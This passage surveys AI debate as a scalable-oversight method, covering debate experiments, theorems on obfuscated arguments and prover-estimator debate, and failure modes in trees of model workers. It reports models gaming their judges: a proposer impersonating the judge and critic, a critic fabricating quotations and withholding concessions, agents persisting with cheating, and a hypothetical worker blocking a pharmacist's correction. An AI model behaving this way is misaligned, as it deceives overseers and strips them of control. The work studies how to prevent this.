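In 2023, Anthropic trained debaters based on Claude 2, along with a model to judge them. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, and received a higher reward the more strongly the judge favoured its side. The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But accuracy didn't clearly depend on how strong the debaters were, so better judging may explain much of the gain. Accuracy was also lower when one debater was stronger than the other.

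In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael claimed to be the first to show the result stated in the title. In their view, earlier attempts to train debaters had not shown a significant improvement.

One weakness of these trials is that the judge hasn't read the story, so a debater can help just by quoting it. Debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text, which suggests that debate was partly a way to look things up. That would still help a pharmacist find facts in a 300-page record, but it wouldn't help her judge an argument about pharmacology.

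### When the judge can see everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed the hidden information. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic. No model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. Earlier studies had often required consultants to do so, which made consultancy look worse than it should.

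The score in the table averages the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 or +7.3 points, depending on the prompt |
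| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Where the critic helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims instead of merely summarising them. Both conditions failed in the last two pairings, where judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken. This is more a hypothesis than a finding, because there were only five pairings. Their later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics problems and concludes that the judge has to be above some minimum level of ability.

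One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, which would make debates less expensive to run. But these models hadn't been trained to win, so the experiment shows what a fairly cooperative critic can do and doesn't test whether the game makes debaters honest.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, came a little closer in 2026 by imitating training without changing the models. It generated 50 solutions per problem and 50 critiques of each, then selected those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge liked lowered accuracy when there was no critic and raised it when there was one. Selecting the most damaging critiques helped essentially no more than using ordinary ones. The group tested only 28 problems in its main experiment and couldn't rule out small effects.

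### Trained debaters

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained debaters with full reinforcement learning. One Gemini model learned to play both a proposer, which solves a mathematics problem, and a critic, which attacks the solution. A weaker Gemini model judged each debate eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

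By comparison, a proposer trained against the same judge without a critic learned to fool the judge. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed, and inserted comments impersonating the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included such impersonation. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the proposer's accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%). A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that declines after its peak is much less useful.

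Training didn't make the critic honest. It was prompted to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded anything, because conceding reduced its reward. It pointed out real gaps in the solutions but also complained about trivial ambiguities in the problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its ability to reason at length, the critic invented quotations from the proposer and wrote its accusations in capitals. A rebuttal from the proposer then helped. An extra round made no difference with Elasky and colleagues' untrained debaters, but it may matter once critics learn to mislead the judge.

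The results for the proposer were more encouraging. In one experiment, the researchers instructed it to give wrong answers. It did so at first, and once wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. But training on the judge's verdicts overrode the instruction, and the proposer eventually solved the problems as accurately as usual. This happened even when the critic was instructed to mislead a weakened judge and kept making up errors. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. The researchers call this a fairly mild test, because a bad aim that comes from a prompt may be easier to remove than a learned one.

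A proposer can learn to answer correctly even if the critic is dishonest, at least in mathematics. This matters because the user normally sees only the proposer's answer. A pharmacist who reads the whole debate would also be exposed to the critic's bluffs.

The result also depended on a word limit. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks, and the judge accepted nearly all of them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic to persuade the judge of the true verdict, whichever side it favoured, and it improved slowly. The same model quickly learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, so its difficulty was in persuading the judge. This is some evidence against the hope that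 lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Comparing two answers, as the human judges did, isn't enough by itself either. When the judge compared pairs of solutions without a critic, the proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster.

Other attempts have gone worse. In a smaller experiment by Wells and colleagues, also on mathematics, trained critics learned to denounce correct solutions in harsh language. In a longer version of the game, the critic first agreed with the proposer, then attacked in the final turn, when the proposer could not reply. The weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions, although the proposer's accuracy still rose. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails* (2026), report misaligned incentives in a related game with trained debaters, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

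### People as judges

All the judges in the trained-debater experiments were models, and people may react differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known scientific topics. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments.

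Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, only a little above the 50% they would get by guessing. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which isn't a significant change. The best result came from combining several people's votes and giving some more weight than others, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Accuracy on related claims that the debaters hadn't discussed also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that could easily be chance.

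Model judges started much higher and gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall wasn't quite statistically significant. The debaters followed prompts and hadn't been trained to win, so people might judge less accurately if the debaters had practised on human judges.

### Debaters that outgrow the judge

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games for every one it loses. Each model had a general rating, based on how people rate chatbots, and separate ratings for overseeing and for resisting oversight in four games.

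They then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply, as they do for the workers in a tree. More steps mean smaller gaps but also more chances to fail, so the researchers looked for the best number. Their estimates for a total gap of 400 points are:

| Game | Chance of success |
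|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

All four figures fall further as the system being overseen gets stronger. Debate does best partly because more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge, while more capable judges did better. This may be because both debaters improve together and cancel each other out. Engels and colleagues estimate that debate has only about an even chance of success, even assuming that the debaters oppose each other and don't cooperate to deceive the judge.

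Critics of debate doubt that a judge can follow a much more capable debater, because people struggle to explain ideas across much smaller differences in ability. Supporters reply that the judge only has to understand the last small claim in dispute, not the whole argument, and that developers should keep the gap in ability small by using each model to oversee the next. To get smaller steps, one researcher has suggested weakening a strong model by adding controlled noise to its internal activity. But if abilities appear suddenly, small changes in noise could still produce large gaps.

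### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how such an argument might go if developers trained a system by debate to make it honest. Elasky and colleagues summarise what it depends on, which comes to roughly the following:

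- **A trustworthy reward.** The judge's verdicts have to favour correct answers reliably enough for training.
- **Convergence.** Training has to bring the debaters close to the best strategy, since a theorem about the best strategy doesn't apply to debaters that are still far from it.
- **Exploration.** The debaters have to try enough different strategies. If a debater never gives an honest answer about some topic, training can't reward it for doing so.
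- **No obfuscated arguments.** A debater mustn't be able to win with an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

None of these requires the debaters to be honest at the start. But the model also has to stay honest after the debates stop, because when a user takes its opening answer, there is no opponent to point out a lie.

The mathematics experiments give some support to the first assumption, though only with a word limit and on problems with definite answers. Buhl and colleagues say that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and that developers need much better ones before they can rely on it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a system after building it, whereas engineers in industries where accidents kill people use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

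### When an honest verdict isn't enough

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that getting accurate statements from both debaters and the right verdict from the judge doesn't determine which true things the debaters say, or what else those statements convey.

For the drug question, one debater might defend half the usual dose by working through the kidney figures, and another by telling true stories about patients who became seriously ill on the full dose. Both are right about the dose, and both could win. But the stories may also make the pharmacist distrust the drug and prescribe a competitor's product to her next ten patients. A debater that wanted this outcome could choose the stories without lying or risking a loss.

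## Can an honest debater win without far more work than its opponent?

Rules that favour honesty are little use if the winning strategy takes more computation than the honest debater has. If a liar can make up an argument in a minute, but finding the mistake in it takes a thousand years, training will favour the liar, even if a theorem shows that the honest debater wins under perfect play. Researchers study this using complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve.

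### What perfect debaters could settle

The earliest debate theorem did not account for how much work the debaters had to do. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows as a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Theorists treat this as a rough definition of a feasible computation. An exponential running time might instead double with every extra letter.

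Without a debate, such a judge can still check a solution that someone else proposes. The questions it can settle this way form a class called NP. A Sudoku puzzle, for example, can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid. Irving and colleagues proved that, with a debate and perfect play, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A computer can try every line of play in turn and reuse the same memory each time, but the number of lines grows exponentially with the number of moves. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

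The extra power comes from taking turns. Let $H(q,x,y) = 1$ mean that the judge sides with the first debater after hearing question $q$, statement $x$ and reply $y$. The first debater can then win a debate of two turns exactly when

$$\exists x \; \forall y : H(q,x,y) = 1$$

In words, some statement $x$ holds up against every possible reply $y$. For the drug question, $x$ might be a dose with the reasons for it, and $y$ any objection. Each further turn adds another "some" or "every", and a polynomial number of turns is enough to decide any problem in PSPACE.

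Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose the first debater claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. It has to say how many are in each half, and answers 15 up to 50 and 11 above. The second debater knows that 15 is right, so it challenges the 11. The first debater splits that range into 6 primes up to 75 and 5 above, and the second challenges the 5. A few rounds later, the first debater has to claim that a single number, say 91, is prime, and the judge notices that 91 is 7 × 13. The judge has only added some numbers and tested one of them. Since each round halves the range, a range of a million numbers takes about 20 rounds.

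But the second debater had to know the right count for every range. For numbers up to $n$ bits long, the fastest method that Irving and colleagues mention takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps. At 200 bits, a computer performing $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about 40,000 years. The theorem avoids this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues describe their results as only analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

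### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters have limits that dishonest ones can exploit. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this kept happening in their debates between people about physics. Even after they changed the rules to deal with evasive and ambiguous answers, dishonest debaters could still build long arguments with a fatal flaw in one or two steps, and neither side could say where the flaw was. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments, and they constructed one for every physics question they were studying.

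The dishonest debater starts with a false answer and picks a related subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true. It argues that the subclaim is true and that the subclaim implies the answer. At least one of these two statements must be false, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater then supports each statement with another pair built the same way, and so on. After ten rounds, the flaw could be in any of 1,024 places.

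Barnes and Christiano also give a simplified example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a number with 617 digits, made by multiplying two very large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. The honest debater says that the number has smaller prime factors, and supports this with the test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it has none, because:

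1. there is no prime factor below some number $X$;
2. there is no prime factor above $X$.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. It can't reliably tell which, because if it could, it could find a factor by halving the range about a thousand times. It can therefore only reply that there is a mistake somewhere, but the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. If the judge accepts this reply, no long argument can win, even a correct one, but if he rejects it, obfuscated arguments win.

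Checking a few steps doesn't help the judge much in telling the two arguments apart, because every step of the honest argument is right and so is almost every step of the dishonest one. If one step in 1,024 is false, a judge who checks ten at random will find it about 1% of the time. A judge who can check every step doesn't need a debate, since both sides can write out their whole arguments.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA-2048 argument would fool a judge. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a huge number, so finding no mistake is good evidence for the proof. The physics debates offered no similar way to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones, partly because the honest arguments were long too. Two honest arguments contained around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The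 judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

The problem is likely to arise wherever expertise is hard to put into words. A pharmacologist may be sure that the full dose is dangerous because she has seen it harm similar patients. Her opponent presents a model of the patient's body, with a thousand small steps, that "proves" the dose is safe. She can tell from experience that the conclusion is wrong, but not which step to attack. In Barnes and Christiano's terms, her reason for knowing the answer has a different structure from any argument a layperson could follow.

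They conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can only trust answers to problems in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also toss coins. Debate then loses most of its theoretical advantage over checking a solution directly. They expect the same problem to limit amplification. The judge can still trust an argument that is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many of them. Later theorems have developed both ideas.

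### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by limiting debate to arguments that a debater can write out in full. In the basic version:

1. One debater carries out the task and writes down every step.
2. Its opponent points to a step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

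Doubly-efficient debate is so named because both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently. If the task takes $T$ steps, the honest debater needs on the order of $T \log T$ steps to win, which is little more than doing the task. Even unlimited computing power doesn't help its opponent, because a false answer has to include a false step, and the honest debater can find that step by doing the task itself and comparing.

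For the drug question, a debater might go through the 300-page record and state whether each line mentions anything that slows the drug's removal. Its opponent points to a line on page 212, and the pharmacist reads it. With RSA-2048, the dishonest debater has to write down a check of every candidate factor below $X$ instead of just asserting that there are no factors in that range, which it can't do because there are more candidates than atoms in the observable universe.

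The protocol's main limitation is that the honest debater, like its opponent, must write out its whole argument. It can propose its own plan for solving a problem, but it must justify the plan in steps that a person could check, given enough time. A pharmacologist who knows from experience that a dose is dangerous can't win unless she can turn that experience into such an argument.

The basic version also assumes that each step has a definite answer, although people often disagree. A second version therefore uses probabilities. For each step, the debater doing the task estimates what share of people would say yes. The two debaters then choose a random number together, so that neither controls it, and use it to pick "yes" or "no" with that probability. This addresses a problem that Irving and colleagues left open in 2018, which is that a dishonest debater simulating chance events could choose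 events that are each plausible but add up to something absurd.

If the opponent challenges an estimate, the judge asks real people. In one of the paper's examples, a debater reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out a study and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. After a challenge, human raters review it, and the debater wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

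The result of the task also mustn't be too sensitive to individual opinions. The theorem measures this sensitivity with a number $K$, such that changing each opinion's probability by at most $\epsilon$ changes the probability of the final result by at most $K\epsilon$. $K$ is small when the result is an average of many opinions, but large when it depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, because changing a single answer reverses the result. Under these rules, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and the judge can raise this by running several debates and taking the majority result.

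### How large is a constant?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the amount of human judgement as constant, by which they mean that it depends on $K$ but not on the length of the task. In the protocol they give, the number of human answers that the judge needs after a challenge is

$$r = 192\,d^2 \ln 100, \qquad d = \lceil 150K \rceil$$

| $K$ | $d$ | Human answers after a challenge |
|---|---|---|
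| 1 | 150 | About 20 million |
| 2 | 300 | About 80 million |
| 10 | 1,500 | About 2 billion |

Even at $K = 1$, settling one disputed step would take about 83 years of full-time work at 30 seconds per answer, because the judge has to detect an error of about a sixth of a percentage point in the debater's estimate.

Some of this number comes from loose bounds in the proof, since an ordinary statistical estimate with the same precision would need about 2 million answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and they recommend the constants in the Lean version over these. The judge needs no human answers if nobody challenges a step.

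The honest debater also has to do a lot of work, because it estimates each probability by simulating people's answers. Under the formula, a task of 10,000 steps with $K = 1$ needs about 60 million simulated answers per step. This amount of work is polynomial, so it counts as efficient. A practical version would probably have a model predict each probability directly, but its predictions would still have to be extremely accurate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may overestimate how well models can predict human judgement.

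### Making the prover find the mistake

Prover-estimator debate returns to splitting claims without writing everything out. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the idea in June 2025. The July 2026 version, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, after three of the authors found and fixed an error in it.

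The prover argues for an answer, and the estimator only has to say how likely things are. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
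4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from the old one in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim.
6. At the lowest level, a person judges a claim that is small enough to check, and the prover scores in the same way against the person's verdict.

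The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the estimator gives a bottom-level claim a probability of 0.3 and the prover says this is too low. The prover gains 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 points if the person finds the claim true and loses 0.3 points if the person finds it false.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. In earlier debates, the honest side would have had to find it. Here the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover then has to pick a subclaim and say whether 90% is too high or too low. If it picks at random and says "too low", it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator wins without finding the flaw because the prover can't find a mistake in its probabilities.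 The estimator could treat RSA-2048 the same way, by running the fast test and spreading its doubt over the ranges where a factor might be.

The main theorem has two parts. Here $d$ is the number of levels of splitting, and $\rho$ measures how fragile the argument is.

- **Completeness.** Suppose the prover knows the answer to the question and to every subclaim that could come up, and its way of splitting the question is stable. By answering honestly, it can then earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ points on average against any estimator, however powerful.
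- **Soundness.** For any prover, there is an estimator, not too much larger than the prover, that limits the prover's average score to
$$\frac{P(\text{the prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$
where $\eta$ is a margin of error. A smaller margin requires a larger estimator.

So a prover that is right half the time earns at most about half as much as an honest prover with a stable argument.

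### Stability

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. The earlier definition used the probability of each subclaim given the others, and the corrected one uses each subclaim's overall probability.

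Ten subclaims can support a conclusion in a fragile way or a sturdy one:

| | The conclusion needs all ten | Any seven are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the conclusion if each subclaim has probability 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Probability of the conclusion if each subclaim has probability 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Stability, $\rho$ (lower is better) | 10 | 2.5 |

The probabilities in the table assume that the subclaims are independent, but $\rho$ allows for the worst combination of errors. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs all of them. Putting an error in one subclaim, chosen at random, gives each a 10% chance of being wrong and always makes the conclusion fail, so $\rho = 1/0.1 = 10$. If any seven are enough, four have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail, which gives each a 40% chance of being wrong, so $\rho = 1/0.4 = 2.5$.

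Stability matters because a dishonest estimator can treat a true argument as an honest estimator treats an obfuscated one. With one level of splitting and rewards set for $\rho = 2.5$, an honest prover expects $1/2.5^2 = 0.16$ points. If the conclusion needs all ten subclaims, the estimator can claim that exactly one of them is false and reject the answer. The prover loses its 0.16 points and gets only 0.1 back when a person confirms one of the subclaims, so the estimator gains overall. If any seven subclaims are enough, the estimator has to claim that at least four are false. Its probabilities are then off by an average of 0.4 or more, and the prover gains at least 0.4 by choosing the least accurate one.

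An honest prover can therefore lose with a true but fragile argument, but the soundness half of the theorem doesn't assume stability, so a dishonest prover still can't gain from a false argument. Without stability, the system may reject arguments it should have accepted, which makes it less useful but not less safe. Developers could notice this, because the prover's average score would stay below the level an honest prover can reach with a stable argument. The prover also needs only one stable way to split a question, and training rewards it for finding one.

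The pharmacist's argument about the kidneys is fragile. If it needs all four of her answers, $\rho$ is 4, the same as the number of subclaims. Evidence from many clinical trials is less fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two-thirds of the published studies found effective. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are. Mathematical proofs are usually fragile, and the paper suggests that provers could write them in a language such as Lean for a computer to check, and use debate for less exact claims.

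Training also takes fewer debates when $\rho$ is low. With ten subclaims at each of four levels, a critic who picked subclaims at random would find a single flaw about once in $10^4$ debates. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of $\rho^4$ debates to give a useful signal, which is about 39 if $\rho$ is 2.5.

### How far the prover-estimator theorem reaches

The estimator's effort is "comparable" to the prover's only if each claim has few subclaims. The bound on the estimator's size contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims, because the estimator has to consider every combination of true and false answers. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. But an argument can be stable with few subclaims. For example, $\rho$ is 1.5 if any two of three subclaims are enough to establish the claim.

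The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but doesn't give a practical way to build one. The proof constructs it by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions where debate would be useful, so training has to find such an estimator another way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an opponent that has adapted to it.

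The paper also proves that if training reaches an equilibrium of this kind, the prover will nearly always answer correctly. But the proof requires the assumptions to hold on almost every question. For example, with $\rho = 4$ and three levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees that more than 95% of answers are correct if the prover lacks the necessary knowledge on at most one question in 25,600 and its arguments are unstable on at most one in 25,600. Real provers might do well under weaker conditions, but the theorem doesn't show this.

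One critic was very impressed by the formal work but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions recursively. This seems right for now, because the theorem identifies a kind of argument that is safe from obfuscation, but nobody knows how many important questions have such arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relied on a forthcoming protocol that needed a stability assumption, so its strength also depends on how many do.

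All of these guarantees hold on average over many questions, so a judge may still get individual questions wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems, with guarantees that hold in the worst case. The protocol also makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. It therefore depends less on the order of training, but it still needs stable arguments.

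### How little the judge has to read

A debate can produce a transcript far too long for any person to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of it the judge needs to inspect. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest total number of bits a judge can read from the question and the transcript and still be sure of deciding correctly.

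Suppose a calculation consists of about a million simple operations, each of which combines two bits into one. One debater writes down the result of every operation. If the final answer is wrong, its opponent can point to an operation whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge needs 20 bits to read which operation this is, since $2^{20}$ is about a million, and 3 more to read its two inputs and its claimed result. So 23 bits are enough, and 20 of them only say where to look. In general, for a calculation with $s$ operations, the judge needs at most

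$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. The debaters can also apply this method to the judge's own work in a longer debate. One of them writes out everything the judge would have computed, and the other points to a single mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that every problem that debate can efficiently decide needs a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the length of the input, $n$.

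They give a figure of around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, though the exact number depends on the problem. If the calculation takes $n^3$ operations, the formula gives about 63 bits, which is still tiny. The judge can't do much better, because he needs at least $\log_2 n$ bits for any problem whose answer can depend on every part of the input. Checking places at random saves at most about 3 bits if he must be right at least two-thirds of the time.

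This is much more encouraging than 20 million human answers, but the two figures measure different things, since the judge reads the 23 bits without error and the 20 million answers are repeated opinions on one disputed question. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge's work stays so small when debaters have limited computing power or when the problem depends on human values.

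### What the theorems require of the models

| Result | What an honest debater must be able to do | What a dishonest opponent may have | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with perfect play (2018) | Play perfectly, which can take exponential time | Unlimited computing power | Judges the claim that the debate ends on |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2024) | Do the task, write out every step so that a person could check it, and predict human judgements accurately | Unlimited computing power | Checks one disputed step, which may take millions of answers if people disagree |
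| Prover-estimator debate (2026) | As prover, know the answer to every subclaim and find a stable way to split the question. As estimator, give probabilities in which the prover can't find a mistake | As estimator, unlimited computing power. As prover, somewhat less than the honest estimator | Judges one small claim at the bottom |
| Debate query complexity (2026) | Write out or check a whole calculation, with unlimited computing power | Unlimited computing power | Reads a few dozen bits |

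All of these theorems assume that each debater tries to beat the other, so they don't cover two debaters that cooperate against the judge. They also don't show that training will find the winning strategies. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should centre on learning.

The judge has to be reliable too, at least on the small claims he decides. Doubly-efficient debate allows people to disagree, but it treats their typical opinion as the standard of correctness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors as an unsolved problem for prover-estimator debate. If most pharmacists hold the same mistaken belief about how the liver handles a drug, a debate that depends on that belief will reward the debater who repeats it.

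## Do honest and legible parts make a safe whole?

The debate theorems are about the whole game and assume little about each debater. Supporters of trees of workers instead set standards for each worker and count on the tree being safe as a result. Even if everyone in the pharmacist's tree is honest, writes clearly and rarely makes mistakes, she still needs a reason to believe that their combined answer is safe to act on.

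### Patterns that spread through a group

In his argument about attacks, Christiano assumed that a group stays corrigible as long as all its members do. He called this an important open question and gave two ways the assumption could fail.

In the first, the group selects for whatever spreads best. Workers pick up phrases, habits and advice from the messages they read. Suppose one reply says "check the dose history first". If each reader passes this advice on to two others, it reaches 1,024 workers at the tenth step. If readers pass it on less than once on average, it dies out. Advice that ends with "include this in every reply" therefore has an advantage, whether or not it helps the patient. Christiano worried that some of these patterns could eventually become powerful optimisers with goals that no worker has. He thought researchers could probably prevent this by making whole groups more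 reliable and harder to attack, just as they would with individuals. But he found the subject confusing and said the tools to analyse it were missing.

Models copy each other. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes groups of agents that ran on the same model and chose between two opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen agent learned the others' opinions and stated its own. Starting from an even split, a group reliably moved towards the opinion that the model favoured. A large enough starting majority for the other opinion could reverse this, although no agent had instructions to conform. The result shows that a group can settle on an opinion its members wouldn't have chosen alone, but a popular opinion is very different from a pattern with its own goals.

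The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a messier case. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) notes that one agent, in its reasoning, gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. OpenAI had cleared the agents' first message board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Anderson argues that clearing a board like this favours the most persistent groups. But agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it isn't clear how much they corrupted each other. Anderson also mentions research in which this kind of spread was easy to prevent, at least for now.

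### What the user values, and what to do about it

Christiano's second failure can occur without selection. One worker answers "What does the user want?", and another answers "What behaviour is best according to those values?"

In the drug case, suppose the first worker reads the record and correctly replies that the patient wants to stay healthy and not to worry. The second worker receives only these two values and some possible actions, and scores each action out of 10 on each value. The scores here are invented.

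| Action | Health | Freedom from worry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the risks and let the patient decide | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Prescribe half the usual dose and don't mention the risks | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| The same, and block the pharmacist from stopping the prescription | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The second worker honestly reports that the third action is best. The patient would also want to know the risks, and the pharmacist would want to be able to stop the drug, but neither wish was on the list. Adding them would fix this case, but a longer list will still leave something out. The more actions the worker considers, the more likely it is to find one that scores well by sacrificing whatever is missing from the list.

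Both workers meet the honesty criterion. One described the patient's values and the other applied the description. Together they behave like an agent that pursues a fixed guess about someone's values and treats correction as an obstacle, which is the kind of agent Christiano wanted to avoid. The pharmacist would spot the problem if she read both messages. But in a tree of 5,461 workers, she reads only the answers addressed to her, and a subtler plan might look fine.

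It might be safer to ask which of these the pharmacist would approve of, since her approval covers things nobody thought to list. But someone still has to know that this question is safer. Christiano concluded that the person running the system needs more than common sense and must understand which kinds of optimisation make a group resist correction. He thought a paranoid person might conceivably manage this already, but his optimism rested mainly on future progress in the theory.

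### Searching for better ways to think

Vaniver has a related worry about trees that invent new methods. A tree that uses only methods people already trust can be safe, but it can't do much that people don't already know how to do. He contrasts a tree of people carrying out one particular search with a tree that searches over *ways of searching*. The second may be more capable because it can improve itself, but the method it finds may have an aim that nobody chose.

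Suppose the pharmacist's tree writes a thousand procedures for approving drugs, tries each on 500 closed cases, and keeps the one with the best record. The winner might be a procedure for finding approvals nobody will question later. It does well on the closed cases because good approvals drew few questions. On new cases, one worker receives "What made pharmacists question approvals like this?" and another receives "Rewrite this report without those features." Each worker does exactly what it was asked, but the tree as a whole hides problems from the pharmacist.

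When a reader asked how such a thing could start, the reply was that some worker higher in the tree would have to set up the search. It would therefore at least be possible to forbid it. But testing a new procedure also means sending it to workers who will follow it, and Vaniver considers it a huge security hole for workers to obey any advice that comes with a question. The alternative is to train a separate copy with the procedure built in, but he suspects this would break other guarantees, which rely on the system changing gradually.

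Research on embedded agency treats an agent as made of parts and as part of the world it acts on. It calls the general problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against each other *subsystem alignment*, and it gives three reasons why the parts come to have different aims.

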